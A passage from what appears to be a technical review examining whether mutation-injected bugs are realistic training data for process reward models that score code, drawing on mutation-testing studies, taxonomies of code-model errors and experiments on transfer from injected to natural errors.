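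The 73% coupling rate also depends on how many mutants the researchers make and how strictly they define coupling. A fault counts as coupled if it has even one coupled mutant, so a tool that makes more mutants is more likely to produce one. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* therefore drew equal-sized samples when it compared tools. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) examined 32,002 mutants from 31 operators alongside 144 real faults, and graded the strength of coupling instead of counting it as present or absent. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault, and about half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant.

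A low share of useful mutants mostly wastes a tester's computing time, because a suite that kills every mutant also kills the useful ones. But in a PRM's training data, each record contributes to the average loss. If 1 record in 100 resembles a real mistake, most of the training is on the other 99.

### Do mutants look like real bugs?

The largest study comparing the size of mutants and real faults is *Mutations: How Close Are They to Real Faults?* by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014). They examined bug fixes in more than 4,000 open-source projects written in C, Java, Python and Haskell, and counted the tokens (the smallest units of code) that each fix changed. According to Stein and colleagues, most of the faulty programs differed significantly from the corrected ones. Gopinath and colleagues concluded that the usual understanding of the competent programmer hypothesis, at least as reflected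 in typical mutation operators, may be incorrect.

Stein and colleagues object that about 40% of the issue-tracker entries developers label as bugs are requests for improvements or other changes, and that fixes often include unrelated edits. They also point out that one mutation can change several tokens. They think requiring a single mutation to reproduce a bug is too strict, because a competent programmer can make two or three small mistakes at once.

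They therefore tried to rebuild real bugs from the corrected code by applying mutations repeatedly. They took 397 bugs from Defects4J, and because some affected more than one file, they treated each of the 471 file changes separately:

1. Parse the corrected file and the faulty file into syntax trees.
2. Apply every available mutation to the corrected tree.
3. Estimate how many edits still separate each result from the faulty tree.
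4. Continue from the result with the lowest total of mutations so far and estimated edits remaining.
5. Stop when the trees match or no mutation brings them closer.

They ran the search with the eleven default operators of Pitest, a widely used Java mutation tool, and then with five broader operators added. These can delete any method call, replace one valid name with another, and insert any constant or return value.

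| Operators | Changes fully rebuilt | Changes not rebuilt at all |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven standard ones | 14 (3%) | 320 (68%) |
| Standard ones plus five broader ones | 27 (6%) | 97 (21%) |

The search partly rebuilt most of the other changes, typically getting 50% to 70% of the way. With the standard operators, all 14 complete matches needed only one mutation. Ma and colleagues' recipe also makes exactly one change by rule, which suggests that such a recipe would recreate very few of the bugs that people leave in large Java programs.

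That conclusion needs some caution. An exact match is much stricter than a resemblance, since a bug that uses 7 where the operator inserts 0 doesn't count. Defects4J also contains bugs from mature software that earlier tests had missed, whereas an MBPP solution is only a few lines long and leaves less room for complicated mistakes. The rate of exact matches could well be higher in MBPP.

With the broader operators, the search applied nearly 2,000 mutations, about four in five of which deleted a method call. Another 254 replaced a name and 99 negated a condition. Swapping one arithmetic operator for another, one of the main edits in Ma and colleagues' rules, helped only three times. A few large changes may dominate these counts, since the longest sequence had 105 mutations, but they can't fully explain such a wide gap.

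If deleting a call from the corrected program brings it closer to the faulty one, the original programmer had left that call out. Much of the difference between these bugs and correct code is therefore missing code, which recipes that replace one line with another reproduce badly. The remaining bugs were hard to rebuild mainly because many faulty programs contained calls or blocks that were absent from the corrected version, and none of the operators could add them. Stein and colleagues doubt that any general rule could add them, because the choice of calls and places to put them is practically unlimited. They suggest learning mutations from past bugs instead. A teacher model can already write new calls and blocks, so this limit applies mainly to fixed rules.

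Despite these failures, Stein and colleagues conclude that the competent programmer hypothesis is probably true. They doubled the number of mutations in each partial match to allow for the missing half, and estimated that 40% of bugs need at most 4 mutations, 60% at most 10 and 80% at most 20. This assumes that the missing half takes as many mutations as the half they found, and it leaves out the changes that the search couldn't rebuild at all. The estimate also counts mutations that no existing operator can make. Even if programmers write nearly correct code, standard mutations usually don't produce the kinds of mistakes they make.

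### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

A mutant might still behave like a real bug even if its code looks different. The earliest evidence comes from a 1996 study by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse, who used a C program of about 1,000 lines with 12 real faults. They looked at how faults corrupt a program's internal state, meaning the values it holds while it runs. According to Papadakis and colleagues, 85% of the corrupted states that mutants produced matched states that real faults produced. Stein and colleagues describe the 85% as the share of real bugs that were simple, which would make it evidence about what bugs look like in code. Just and colleagues also say that the study compared internal states and wrong outputs, which fits the first description better.

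Twelve faults in one small program are too few to settle the question. The result also seems to conflict with Papadakis and colleagues' finding that fewer than 1% of mutants behave like real faults, but the two figures measure different things. Many faults can corrupt a program in similar ways while it runs and still cause different tests to fail.

Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, tested whether such differences matter in practice. Test prioritization puts tests in an order that should expose faults early, which saves time when a full run is slow. If a program has $n$ tests and one fault, and the test in position $t$ is the first to catch it, the order scores

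$$1 - \frac{t}{n} + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

With ten tests, catching the fault on the second gives 0.85 and catching it on the eighth gives 0.25. The researchers scored eight prioritization methods on the 357 real faults and on more than 35,000 mutants of the same programs. They also scored them on a smaller set of mutants, without those that are trivial to kill or that any test suite would kill anyway while killing the others:

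| Faults | Average of the eight methods | "Additional" coverage method | Topic-model method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| All mutants | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Mutants after filtering | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Every method scored better on the full set of mutants than on real faults. Filtering the mutants mostly corrected the average but not the ranking of the methods. The "additional" method, which always chooses the test that runs the most code not yet run, was the best of the eight on mutants and the worst on real faults. The topic-model method, which picks tests whose text covers different topics, was the best on real faults. Luo and colleagues suggest that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults, which would favour a method that covers the code quickly.

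The rankings from the full set of mutants and from the real faults agreed on which method was better in 16 of the 28 pairs of methods, barely more than chance. Seven of the 12 disagreements involved the "additional" method. The ranking on real faults is itself uncertain, because the differences between individual methods on real faults weren't statistically significant. Agreement rose to 22 pairs with a score that also takes each test's running time into account.

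The same thing could happen to someone who chooses between two PRMs by their accuracy on mutated steps, because the PRM with the lower score could be the better one on ordinary programs. Ye and colleagues report this kind of accuracy, 76% on held-out steps.

Ahmed and colleagues studied how realistic mutants are in deep-learning systems, where faults may be in the training process as well as in the code. They compared real faults from four public collections with two kinds of mutants. The first kind is made by changing the training data or training script and training a new model, and the second by altering a trained model, for example by changing some of its weights. The researchers trained every model several times, because two runs of the same script can give different models, and estimated how likely each test input was to reveal each fault.

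They used two measures. For ordinary tests, which either fail or pass, the underlying ideas are

$$\frac{|K(m)\cap K(f)|}{|K(m)|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|K(m)\cap K(f)|}{|K(m)\cup K(f)|}.$$

The left-hand fraction measures coupling and equals 1 if every test that kills the mutant also exposes the fault. The right-hand fraction measures similarity of behaviour and equals 1 only if exactly the same tests detect both the mutant and the fault. If two tests kill a mutant and ten tests, including those two, expose a real fault, the coupling is 1 but the similarity is only 0.2.

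Mutants made before training did better on both measures, but Ahmed and colleagues cite estimates that mutants made after training are roughly 60 to 150 times faster to produce. The earlier mutants may do better because they change the data or the training script, where engineers make mistakes, whereas engineers don't accidentally edit a few weights in a finished model. The advantage may also come partly from how the designers chose the operators, since a leading tool for making mutants before training takes its operators from studies of real faults.

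In this study, a mutant is realistic if tests detect it in a similar way to a real fault, whether or not an engineer would find the two scripts alike. By this standard, `x < k` and `bisect_left` count as realistic versions of each other.

### Why coupling isn't enough for a reward model

Coupling works for testers because a test checks what a program does when it runs, however the program is written. To kill the mutant `x < k`, a test needs a list that contains a number equal to `k`. The same list will expose any program that mishandles this case, whether it uses a loop, a sort or recursion, even if the tester didn't foresee that version.

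A PRM scores text, and the failing test never appears in its input. It must learn from `x < k` what is wrong with `bisect_left`, even though the two have no operator in common. The 73% of real faults that are coupled to some mutant therefore don't show that mutants are suitable training examples. That depends on whether the wrong steps in training resemble the wrong steps the PRM will later score.

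This requirement can be stated more exactly. Let $x$ be a record consisting of a problem, a prefix and a wrong step, and let $\ell(x)$ be the PRM's loss on it. If $p(x)$ is how often the mutation recipe produces the record and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in real use, the loss that matters is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x).$$

The right-hand side shows how to estimate this loss from mutation data, by giving more weight to records that are common in use but rare in training. This estimate works only if $p(x)$ is above zero wherever $q(x)$ is. If the recipe never produces a certain mistake, no amount of mutation data can show how well the PRM handles it. In human code, such mistakes include the wrong algorithms and added blocks that the standard operators could not reproduce.

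A defender of mutation labels could reasonably argue that this condition is too strict. Language models often handle inputs unlike any in their training data, and a PRM starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of code. If pairs such as `x <= k` and `x < k` train it to check code against the task in general, it should also reject `bisect_left`, provided it has already learned what that function returns. Training on simple faults would then help it catch complicated ones, much as tests that kill simple mutants also catch complicated bugs.

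This answer is more convincing when the injected bugs are varied. If every wrong step is a swapped operator, a PRM can lower its loss by learning which operators usually appear in which places, without checking the steps against the problem. A teacher model can supply a mix of wrong constants, missing conditions and misused library functions, which makes such shortcuts less useful.

There is a little evidence that a model trained on injected errors learns something general about errors that also applies to natural ones. Ma and colleagues trained a PRM only on operator changes, and using it to filter StarCoder's ordinary programs had a small and uncertain benefit. The studies of mutants and human bugs can't settle the question, because nearly all of them evaluate tests and none trains a model to recognize faulty code. Settling it requires experiments that train a model on injected errors and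 test it on natural ones.

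## How do the mistakes of code models differ from mutations?

Code models sometimes make mistakes that look like mutations, such as writing `<` where the problem needs `<=`. They also omit imports, call functions that don't exist, misread problems and use algorithms that can't work. Changing one operator in a reference solution produces hardly any of these mistakes. The code before the mistake also differs. In the main recipes for mutation labels, a wrong step always follows reference code, whereas a PRM in use is given the model's own earlier code, including any mistakes in it.

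### What do code models get wrong?

The largest count of model errors covers programs that don't compile or that crash. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 such programs, which seven models had written for 1,651 contest-style problems in C++, C, Java and Rust. GPT-4.1-mini did the sorting. On a sample that human experts had labelled, its labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of failure. The main compile errors, as a percentage of each language's total, were:

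| Error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6 | 35.5 | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| Incompatible types | 20.3 | 21.9 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| Undeclared function | 6.8 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Field or method that doesn't exist | 3.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Swapping an operator produces none of these, except occasionally a clash of types.

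The mix of mistakes also varies between models. Missing imports made up 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's compile errors in C++, but only one of the 102 made by gpt-oss-120b, a more recent model. Mutation rules that fit one model's mistakes could therefore fit another's badly.

These counts leave out programs that run but return a wrong answer, because classifying them requires judging what the program should have done. This is a serious gap for PRM research. PRMs are most useful for wrong answers, since compiling and running the program already reveals the other errors.

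Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, do include wrong answers. They train a code model together with a critic, a second model that predicts whether a program will pass its tests and gives a short diagnosis if it expects a failure. They then classified the failures on 250 problems from LiveCodeBench and APPS. The figures are the percentage of problems that failed in each way:

| Type of failure | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning with tests | With the critic added |
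|---|---|---|---|
| Deep logic or algorithm | 22.7 | 18.3 | 15.1 |
| Assertion mismatch | 20.6 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| Boundary or index | 18.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Import or wrong interface | 14.1 | 9.7 | 6.4 |
| Type or numerical precision | 9.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Runtime exception | 8.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Timeout or complexity | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

These numbers are rough. The first column adds up to 101%, although the model must have solved some of the problems, so either some failures count twice or the table contains an error. The categories also mix causes with symptoms. An assertion mismatch only means that the code gave a wrong answer on a test, which either a boundary error or a bad algorithm could cause.

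From the first column to the last, boundary errors fell by 45% and interface errors by 55%, but algorithm errors by only 33%. If this holds more widely, the errors that mutations imitate badly decline more slowly with better training than those they imitate well, so mutation data become less representative as models improve.

Earlier studies sorted smaller samples by hand. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Tambon and colleagues identified misinterpretations, missing corner cases, invented objects and wrong attributes, while Dou and colleagues found that functional bugs are the most common. Jesse and colleagues provide some support for mutations, since they showed that code-completion models reproduce simple single-statement bugs and that such bugs can be statistically as natural as their corrections.

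Combining these studies into one table of the shares of each bug type would be a mistake. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that many bugs fit several categories, that differences in set-up make comparisons between studies misleading, and that a model may be outdated by the time a study of it appears.

### Which of these errors can a mutation reproduce?

Mutations resemble model mistakes most closely when the mistake is at a boundary. A mutation rule can change `<=` to `<` or shift an index by one, and models make the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues hand-labelled 75 randomly chosen C++ programs that crashed. The largest group, 33 programs, had tried to access something outside its valid range. Not all of these are off-by-one errors, since a program can also crash this way if it builds a list that is too short.

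Omissions resemble mutations much less. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1-mini declares two variables with `uint32_t a, b;` but never includes the header that defines this type. As with the missing `n = 0` discussed earlier, the remaining lines are fine on their own. Changing an operator in a complete program can't produce this kind of omission.

Operator rules can't invent an interface either, but a teacher model can. It could easily replace `xs.append(x)` with `xs.add(x)`, even though Python lists have no `add` method. It is unclear whether teacher models do this often enough, and Ye and colleagues don't report how often theirs did.

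Misread requirements are harder still because they tend to affect several lines at once. Suppose that a model has to write the function from earlier, which counts the numbers in a list that are at most `k`, but takes the limit to apply to their running total:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, k):
    total = 0
    n = 0
    for x in sorted(xs):
        total += x
        if total <= k: n += 1
    return n
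```

For positive numbers, this function counts how many of the smallest ones can be added together without exceeding `k`. With the list `[1, 2, 3]` and `k = 2`, it returns 1 instead of 2, so the usual test catches it. But every operator is correct for the problem that the program solves. Turning the reference solution into this program would require adding a variable, adding a line that updates it and comparing a different quantity with `k`. No single-operator mutation can make all these changes, and neither can a teacher model that rewrites one line at a time.

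It is also hard to say which step is wrong. The misreading begins with `total = 0`, which does no harm by itself, but the count first goes wrong four lines later, at `if total <= k: n += 1`. A wrong algorithm is also hard to trace to one step, because the choice of algorithm is often spread over the whole program.

### Accidental and deliberate bugs

Some model mistakes seem to involve more code than a mutation does. When Nogueira and colleagues' models tried again after receiving the error message, they fully repaired 12% to 15% of the programs for six of the ten compile-error types, such as a missing import. They repaired only 5% for undeclared variables and about 8% for undeclared functions and incompatible types. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that a local edit is enough to fix the first group, whereas fixing the second requires working out how the rest of the program uses the variable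 or function. A mutant is always like the first group in this respect, because restoring the original step repairs it.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that a model made by accident with bugs it made on purpose. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 on real Python projects as an agent that could edit files and run commands. For accidental bugs, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the result if an existing test failed. For deliberate bugs, they told it to introduce a bug. They also examined SWE-Smith, an earlier collection of bugs that rules and language models injected into the same kind of project.

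| | SWE-Smith | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average tokens in the change | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Share of bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 could fix | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

The changes for the accidental bugs are several times larger, but they include the entire new feature. Most of that feature may work, so the mistake itself could still be a single line. Size also isn't a reliable sign of realism, since the changes for the human bugs in SWE-bench Verified average 1.2 files, the same as SWE-Smith and far fewer than the accidental bugs.

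Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort the bugs in each collection by type. The SWE-Smith bugs were skewed towards faulty logic and conditions, while most of the deliberate bugs involved inconsistent bookkeeping or changes to data that the program should have copied. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across the types, close to the distribution of human bugs.

The deliberate and accidental bugs came from the same model, so the bugs a model writes on purpose evidently differ from those it makes by mistake. This is a problem for Ye and colleagues' recipe, which uses a teacher model to make deliberate changes. Using a teacher makes the bugs more varied, but they are still deliberate. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, however, since a model has many more chances to make mistakes when adding a feature than when editing existing code.

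### Are mutants easier to spot?

The one direct comparison of mutants with model errors uses Verilog, a circuit-design language. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave language models a specification and one circuit module and asked whether the module was correct. The reviewing models couldn't run the code, so their task resembles a PRM's, except that they judged finished modules instead of single steps.

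For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct reference, a faulty version written by a language model and a mutant of the reference. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) supplied both kinds of bug. Its mutation rules include swapping plus and minus, swapping "equal" and "not equal", and exchanging the two branches of a conditional expression. With twelve reviewers, this gave 504 judgments on each kind of faulty module:

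| Faulty module | Times a reviewer missed the bug | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 28 of 504 | 5.6% |
| Mutant of the reference | 9 of 504 | 1.8% |

The reviewers missed model errors three times as often as mutations, and ten of the twelve missed model errors more often. Mahmud attributes this to the fact that a mutant changes one visible token, while a model's bug is in code that was generated to look right.

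The difference is probably real but less certain than it looks. Mahmud reports a p-value below 0.001, but that calculation treats the 504 pairs of judgments as independent. They came from twelve reviewers looking at the same 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for most of the 28 misses. The reviewers also rejected more than a fifth of the correct references for these designs, and a reviewer that rejects this often will catch many bugs without understanding them.

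The result also depends on which failures count as bugs. In the full collection of 120 designs, six of the supposedly faulty modules had failed their tests only because of how the simulator works. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the missed bugs.

A model error that is easy to spot can still be similar in kind to a mutation. One faulty module in the collection computes XOR where the specification asks for XNOR, its exact opposite, and an operator rule could have produced the same bug. Mahmud doesn't count how many of the model errors are like this. There seems to be no published study comparing mutants with model errors in Python, the language of the main recipes for mutation labels, though one may exist.

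The experiment can't separate the effect of an error from the effect of the code around it, because the mutant is surrounded by reference code and the model's bug by the model's own code. The reviewers may have seen some of the reference code during training, as Mahmud acknowledges, and would then notice any departure from it.

### Two mismatches

The same two differences separate mutation data from the programs that a PRM scores in use. Let a record consist of a problem $d$, a prefix $h$ and a wrong step $w$. As before, $p$ is how often the mutation recipe produces a record and $q$ is how often it occurs in use. If both involve the same problems, then

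$$\frac{q(d,h,w)}{p(d,h,w)} = \frac{q(h\mid d)}{p(h\mid d)}\times\frac{q(w\mid d,h)}{p(w\mid d,h)}.$$

The left-hand fraction of the product is the prefix mismatch, or how the prefixes that models write differ from those in training. The right-hand fraction is the step mismatch, or how models' mistakes differ from mutations even after the same prefix.

Even if a recipe inserted perfectly realistic mistakes into reference solutions, the code before them would still be reference code rather than code a model wrote. Ban and colleagues mutate queries that their own model writes, so their prefixes are realistic but their mistakes are artificial.

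The prefix mismatch is easy to underestimate because it involves no bug. In the recipes of Ma and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, a problem with a ten-line reference solution provides only ten different prefixes, all from one way of solving it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of writing each line exactly as the reference does. The chance that it reaches line 10 with a prefix from the training data is $0.7^9$, or about 4%. For most of the prefixes the PRM scores, $p(h\mid d)$ is zero.

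This need not be a serious problem, since whether a variable is called `n` or `count` probably has little effect on a PRM's scores. Prefixes that already contain a mistake are more worrying. A mutation is inserted into an otherwise consistent program, so a PRM can learn to recognize it partly by how badly it fits the lines above, but this works only as long as those lines are correct.

In the running-total example, `if total <= k: n += 1` fits the lines above it, and its `<=` correctly expresses "at most". A PRM that has learned to look for inconsistencies may well accept it, along with every later line that continues the same misreading.

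Conversely, a PRM trained on mutations may score a repair as if it were an injected bug. If a model starts a count with `n = 1` and later writes `return n - 1`, the last line makes the program correct. But every `return n - 1` in the PRM's training data would have followed `n = 0`, where it is a bug.

It is unclear how often models build on their own mistakes in this way, but a study of software testing has a related result. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, injected bugs into 145 past changes to three large Python projects and kept only the bugs that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote new tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of its tests enforced the bug, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it.

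The first number is larger because the model could revise each test up to six times until it passed on the faulty code. The experiment also concerns tests, not the next line of a program. But Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study, where such revisions don't seem to have played a role, in which tests written from faulty code caught about 14% of faults instead of 25%. Both results suggest that models tend to treat the code they are given as correct.

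Mutation data contain no lines after a mistake, because each record stops at the changed step. In Ye and colleagues' PPO experiments, however, the PRM assigns a reward to every line through the end of the program, including lines after a mistake, even though its training data had no examples of such lines.

Cao and He avoid this mismatch by training their critic on programs that the current code model has just written, so the training examples contain the model's own mistakes and the later code that builds on them. However, the critic judges whole programs, so it doesn't need to identify which step went wrong.

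### Does PRLCoder's data match its model's errors?

Ye and colleagues address the step mismatch in an appendix to the EMNLP paper. They write that the errors in their mutation data and those in the base model's own code "exhibit significant overlap", and conclude that the mutation data capture common error patterns. Their evidence is a figure whose caption begins "Some examples of the same error distribution". The appendix text doesn't give the number of programs they compared, the error categories, the share of errors in each, or how they classified the errors.

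Examples can show that some injected bugs resemble some model errors, but not how large the overlap is. If only 5% of a model's errors were swapped comparisons, 1,000 failed programs would still contain about 50 of them, more than enough examples for a figure.

A real measurement would start with a random sample of the base model's failed programs, on problems that the mutation data don't cover. Someone would have to find the first wrong step in each, preferably two people working separately, since cases like the running total leave room for disagreement. They would then sort these steps and a random sample of injected ones into the same categories. If $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of the two samples in category $c$, a simple measure of overlap is

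$$O = \sum_c \min(a_c, b_c),$$

which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the samples have no category in common. Suppose that the injected bugs were 60% wrong operators, 25% wrong constants and 15% wrong algorithms, and that the model's errors were 20%, 20% and 60%. The overlap would be $0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55$.

The measured overlap depends heavily on the choice of categories. If the researchers put all three types under "logic error", the overlap in this example would rise to 1 without any change in the data. One way to avoid having to agree on categories is to train a classifier to tell injected steps from model errors and test it on new problems. If it does no better than chance, that is good evidence that the two are similar. Adding the prefixes to the classifier's input would then show how much the surrounding code adds to the difference.

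Researchers could also compare behaviour. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes several measures for mutants and real bugs, including the Ochiai coefficient. For a mutant $m$ and a fault $f$, with $K$ again standing for the set of tests that fail, it is

$$\frac{|K(m)\cap K(f)|}{\sqrt{|K(m)|\,|K(f)|}}.$$

If two tests kill the mutant and ten tests, including those two, expose the fault, the coefficient is $2/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.45. The coefficient can also compare a mutant with a model's failed attempt at the same problem. MBPP's three tests per problem would be too few for this, because they allow only seven combinations of failing tests, so unrelated bugs would often match by chance.

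## Does training on injected errors carry over to errors models make?

Models trained to catch injected errors usually also catch some natural errors (those a model or person made by accident), but a smaller share of them. In the closest experiments, the detection rate is 17 to 86 percentage points lower for natural errors. None of these experiments tests a PRM for code. One trains small language models to notice slips in arithmetic and Sudoku, another trains a coding agent to write better tests, and others train classifiers to find bugs in human-written code.

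### Slips in arithmetic and Sudoku

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and filling in 4×4 Sudoku grids. Four in five training solutions were entirely correct. The rest contained one to four injected errors, each made in three steps:

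1. Replace a correct step with a wrong one.
2. Add the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. Add the original correct step.

The training loss left out the wrong step, so the models practised noticing and repairing errors but not making them.

The researchers based the multiplication errors on mistakes that fine-tuned models made. Half of the addition errors add or drop a carry, and the rest change digits or shift the result by a small amount. To check whether the injected errors matched natural ones, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and sampled 10,000 injected errors at the point where each solution went wrong. For 95% to 99% of the solutions, at least one injected error was identical to the natural one.

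They then cut solutions off immediately after the first error and let the trained model continue. The model recognized the error if it wrote the "mistake" sentence next:

| Model and task | Natural errors the injector could reproduce | Injected errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 95% | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 99% | 83% | 20% |
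| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | not measured | 94% | 8% |

The worst result is the hardest to interpret, because the Sudoku injector may have left out many of the errors that models make. But gemma-3's recognition rate fell by 63 points even though the injector could reproduce nearly all of that model's errors.

The models often recognized an error without correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time. The training therefore improved final answers very little on multiplication. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly 10% for two models and not at all for gemma-3.

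### Why wasn't coverage enough?

Mutation data can be used to estimate performance on natural errors only if the recipe sometimes produces every error that occurs in use, as discussed in an earlier section. The multiplication injector nearly met this condition. Some coverage is necessary for training, since the models learned no self-correction when the Sudoku injector made only illegal moves. But an error that appears once in 10,000 samples counts as covered, even though a model would hardly ever practise on it.

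Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because the injector produced the exact error more than 15% of the time for 70% of Qwen2.5's natural errors and 30% of gemma-3's. Qwen2.5, whose errors the injector matched more closely, also lost less, but it was a specialized mathematics model and much better at multiplication to begin with.

A more likely explanation is that injected and natural errors occur in different places. The injector chooses steps at random, and a capable model can do most of those steps correctly, so it can catch an injected error by redoing the step and getting a different answer. A natural error occurs at a step the model gets wrong, so redoing the step will probably give the same wrong answer.

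Suppose a model does 95% of steps correctly and, on each of the other 5%, makes the same mistake every time it tries the step. If it checks steps by repeating the calculation, it will catch at least 95% of errors injected at random steps, but none of its own. This holds even if the injector writes exactly the same wrong digits as the model. In the previous section's terms, the injector can match $q(w\mid d,h)$, the distribution of the model's errors after a given prefix, and still choose the wrong problems and prefixes.

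Wu and colleagues also considered whether the models failed because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku partly because checking a move only requires looking at the grid. Recognition fell even further on Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking doesn't seem to explain the failure.

A code PRM has some advantages over these models. It is usually a different model from the policy, as in Ye and colleagues' later system, so it may get right what the policy gets wrong, although models trained on similar code probably make many of the same mistakes. A PRM also scores every step, whereas these models had to interrupt their own solution to report an error.

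The recognition rates also don't account for false alarms. Wu and colleagues didn't penalize a model for announcing a mistake where there was none, provided its next step was correct. A model that often announced mistakes would therefore get a high recognition rate even if it wasn't good at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

### A verifier trained on mutants

The drop was much smaller for a model that runs code. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to repair bugs in real Python projects and to write a test for each repair. They trained on 230 problems from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 270 for evaluation.

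After some supervised fine-tuning, the agent learned by reinforcement. For each patch it wrote, the training system made eight mutants, some with fixed rules and some with another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system kept the mutants that the benchmark's own tests rejected. If $S$ is the resulting set of wrong programs and $K$ is the part of it that the agent's test catches, the test earns

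$$\frac{|K|}{|S|} + 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[K=S] + h,$$

where $h$ is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch from the agent, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The middle term is a bonus for catching every wrong program. A test catches a program only if one of its assertions fails, so a crash earns nothing. A correct patch earns 3 points, which is more than all the other rewards combined, so the agent can't do better by writing a wrong patch with a good test.

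The researchers then gave every version of the agent the same collection of repairs to judge. The table shows the percentage of wrong repairs that its tests rejected:

| Source of the wrong repairs | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Share of original misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mutation operators | 72 | 80 | 91 | 68% |
| Operators held out of training | 64 | 73 | 84 | 56% |
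| Mutants from a language model held out of training | 58 | 68 | 79 | 50% |
| Natural wrong repairs by other systems | 51 | 62 | 74 | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For familiar operators, the miss rate fell from 28% to 9%, a drop of about two thirds.

Training on mutants raised the agent's rejection rate by 19 points on familiar mutants and by 23 points on natural wrong repairs. The trained agent's rate was still 17 points lower on natural wrong repairs than on familiar mutants, but the untrained agent's was 21 points lower. Natural wrong repairs are evidently harder to reject with or without the training, so the trained agent's lower rate on them doesn't show that the training failed to carry over.

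Measured in percentage points, none of the benefit was lost. But the agent missed more natural errors than familiar mutants before training, and training removed only 47% of those misses, compared with 68% for familiar mutants, so by this measure a substantial part of the benefit was lost. In the comparison with natural errors, the agent also accepted 78% of correct alternative repairs, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

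Better judgment also led to better repairs. Any errors in the untrained agent's patches were natural, not injected. When the trained agent judged those patches, the share of problems solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

The set $S$ also contains failed patches that the agent wrote in other attempts at the same problem, so the training included some natural errors and this isn't a pure test of injected ones. The mutants do seem to matter, because the share of accepted patches that were correct fell from 41.7% to 29.5% when the researchers removed mutation from the training. The paper also reports a rejection rate of 87.4% on a collection of natural wrong repairs and correct alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% in the table.

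### Why did the test writer do better?

The most important difference is probably that Mohsin and colleagues' agent runs programs, while Wu and colleagues' models only read their own text. Because of coupling, a test can catch a natural error that looks nothing like the mutants. A PRM has only the text, so it is more like Wu and colleagues' models, which did badly.

The training methods also differ. Wu and colleagues' models imitated finished examples of errors and corrections, while the coding agent wrote its own tests, found out which wrong programs they missed, and revised the tests. The mutants also came from the agent's own patches, so the surrounding code looked like the code it would later judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that this kind of match is why reinforcement learning has been better at producing self-correction, but they didn't train a model that way for comparison.

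Size may also matter, since Qwen3-Coder-30B has at least 20 times as many parameters. Mohsin and colleagues repeated their training with 7B and 14B models, and both models solved more problems afterwards. But the paper gives rejection rates by source only for the largest model, so it's unclear whether a smaller model's rejection rate would drop more on natural errors.

The contrast also looks sharper because the models started with different abilities. The untrained coding agent could already reject half of the natural wrong repairs. Wu and colleagues' models showed no self-correction before training on injected errors, so nearly all their ability to self-correct came from that training.

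A mutation-trained PRM shares some features with the models in each experiment. Ye and colleagues trained their PRM by supervised learning on reference code, and it reads code without running it, but it is larger than Wu and colleagues' models and doesn't judge its own work. It would be reasonable to expect a larger loss in transfer than the coding agent's, though these two experiments don't show how much larger.

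### Bug detectors on real code

Before code PRMs existed, software researchers trained classifiers on injected bugs because real ones were scarce, and found that the classifiers worked poorly on real projects. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for this.

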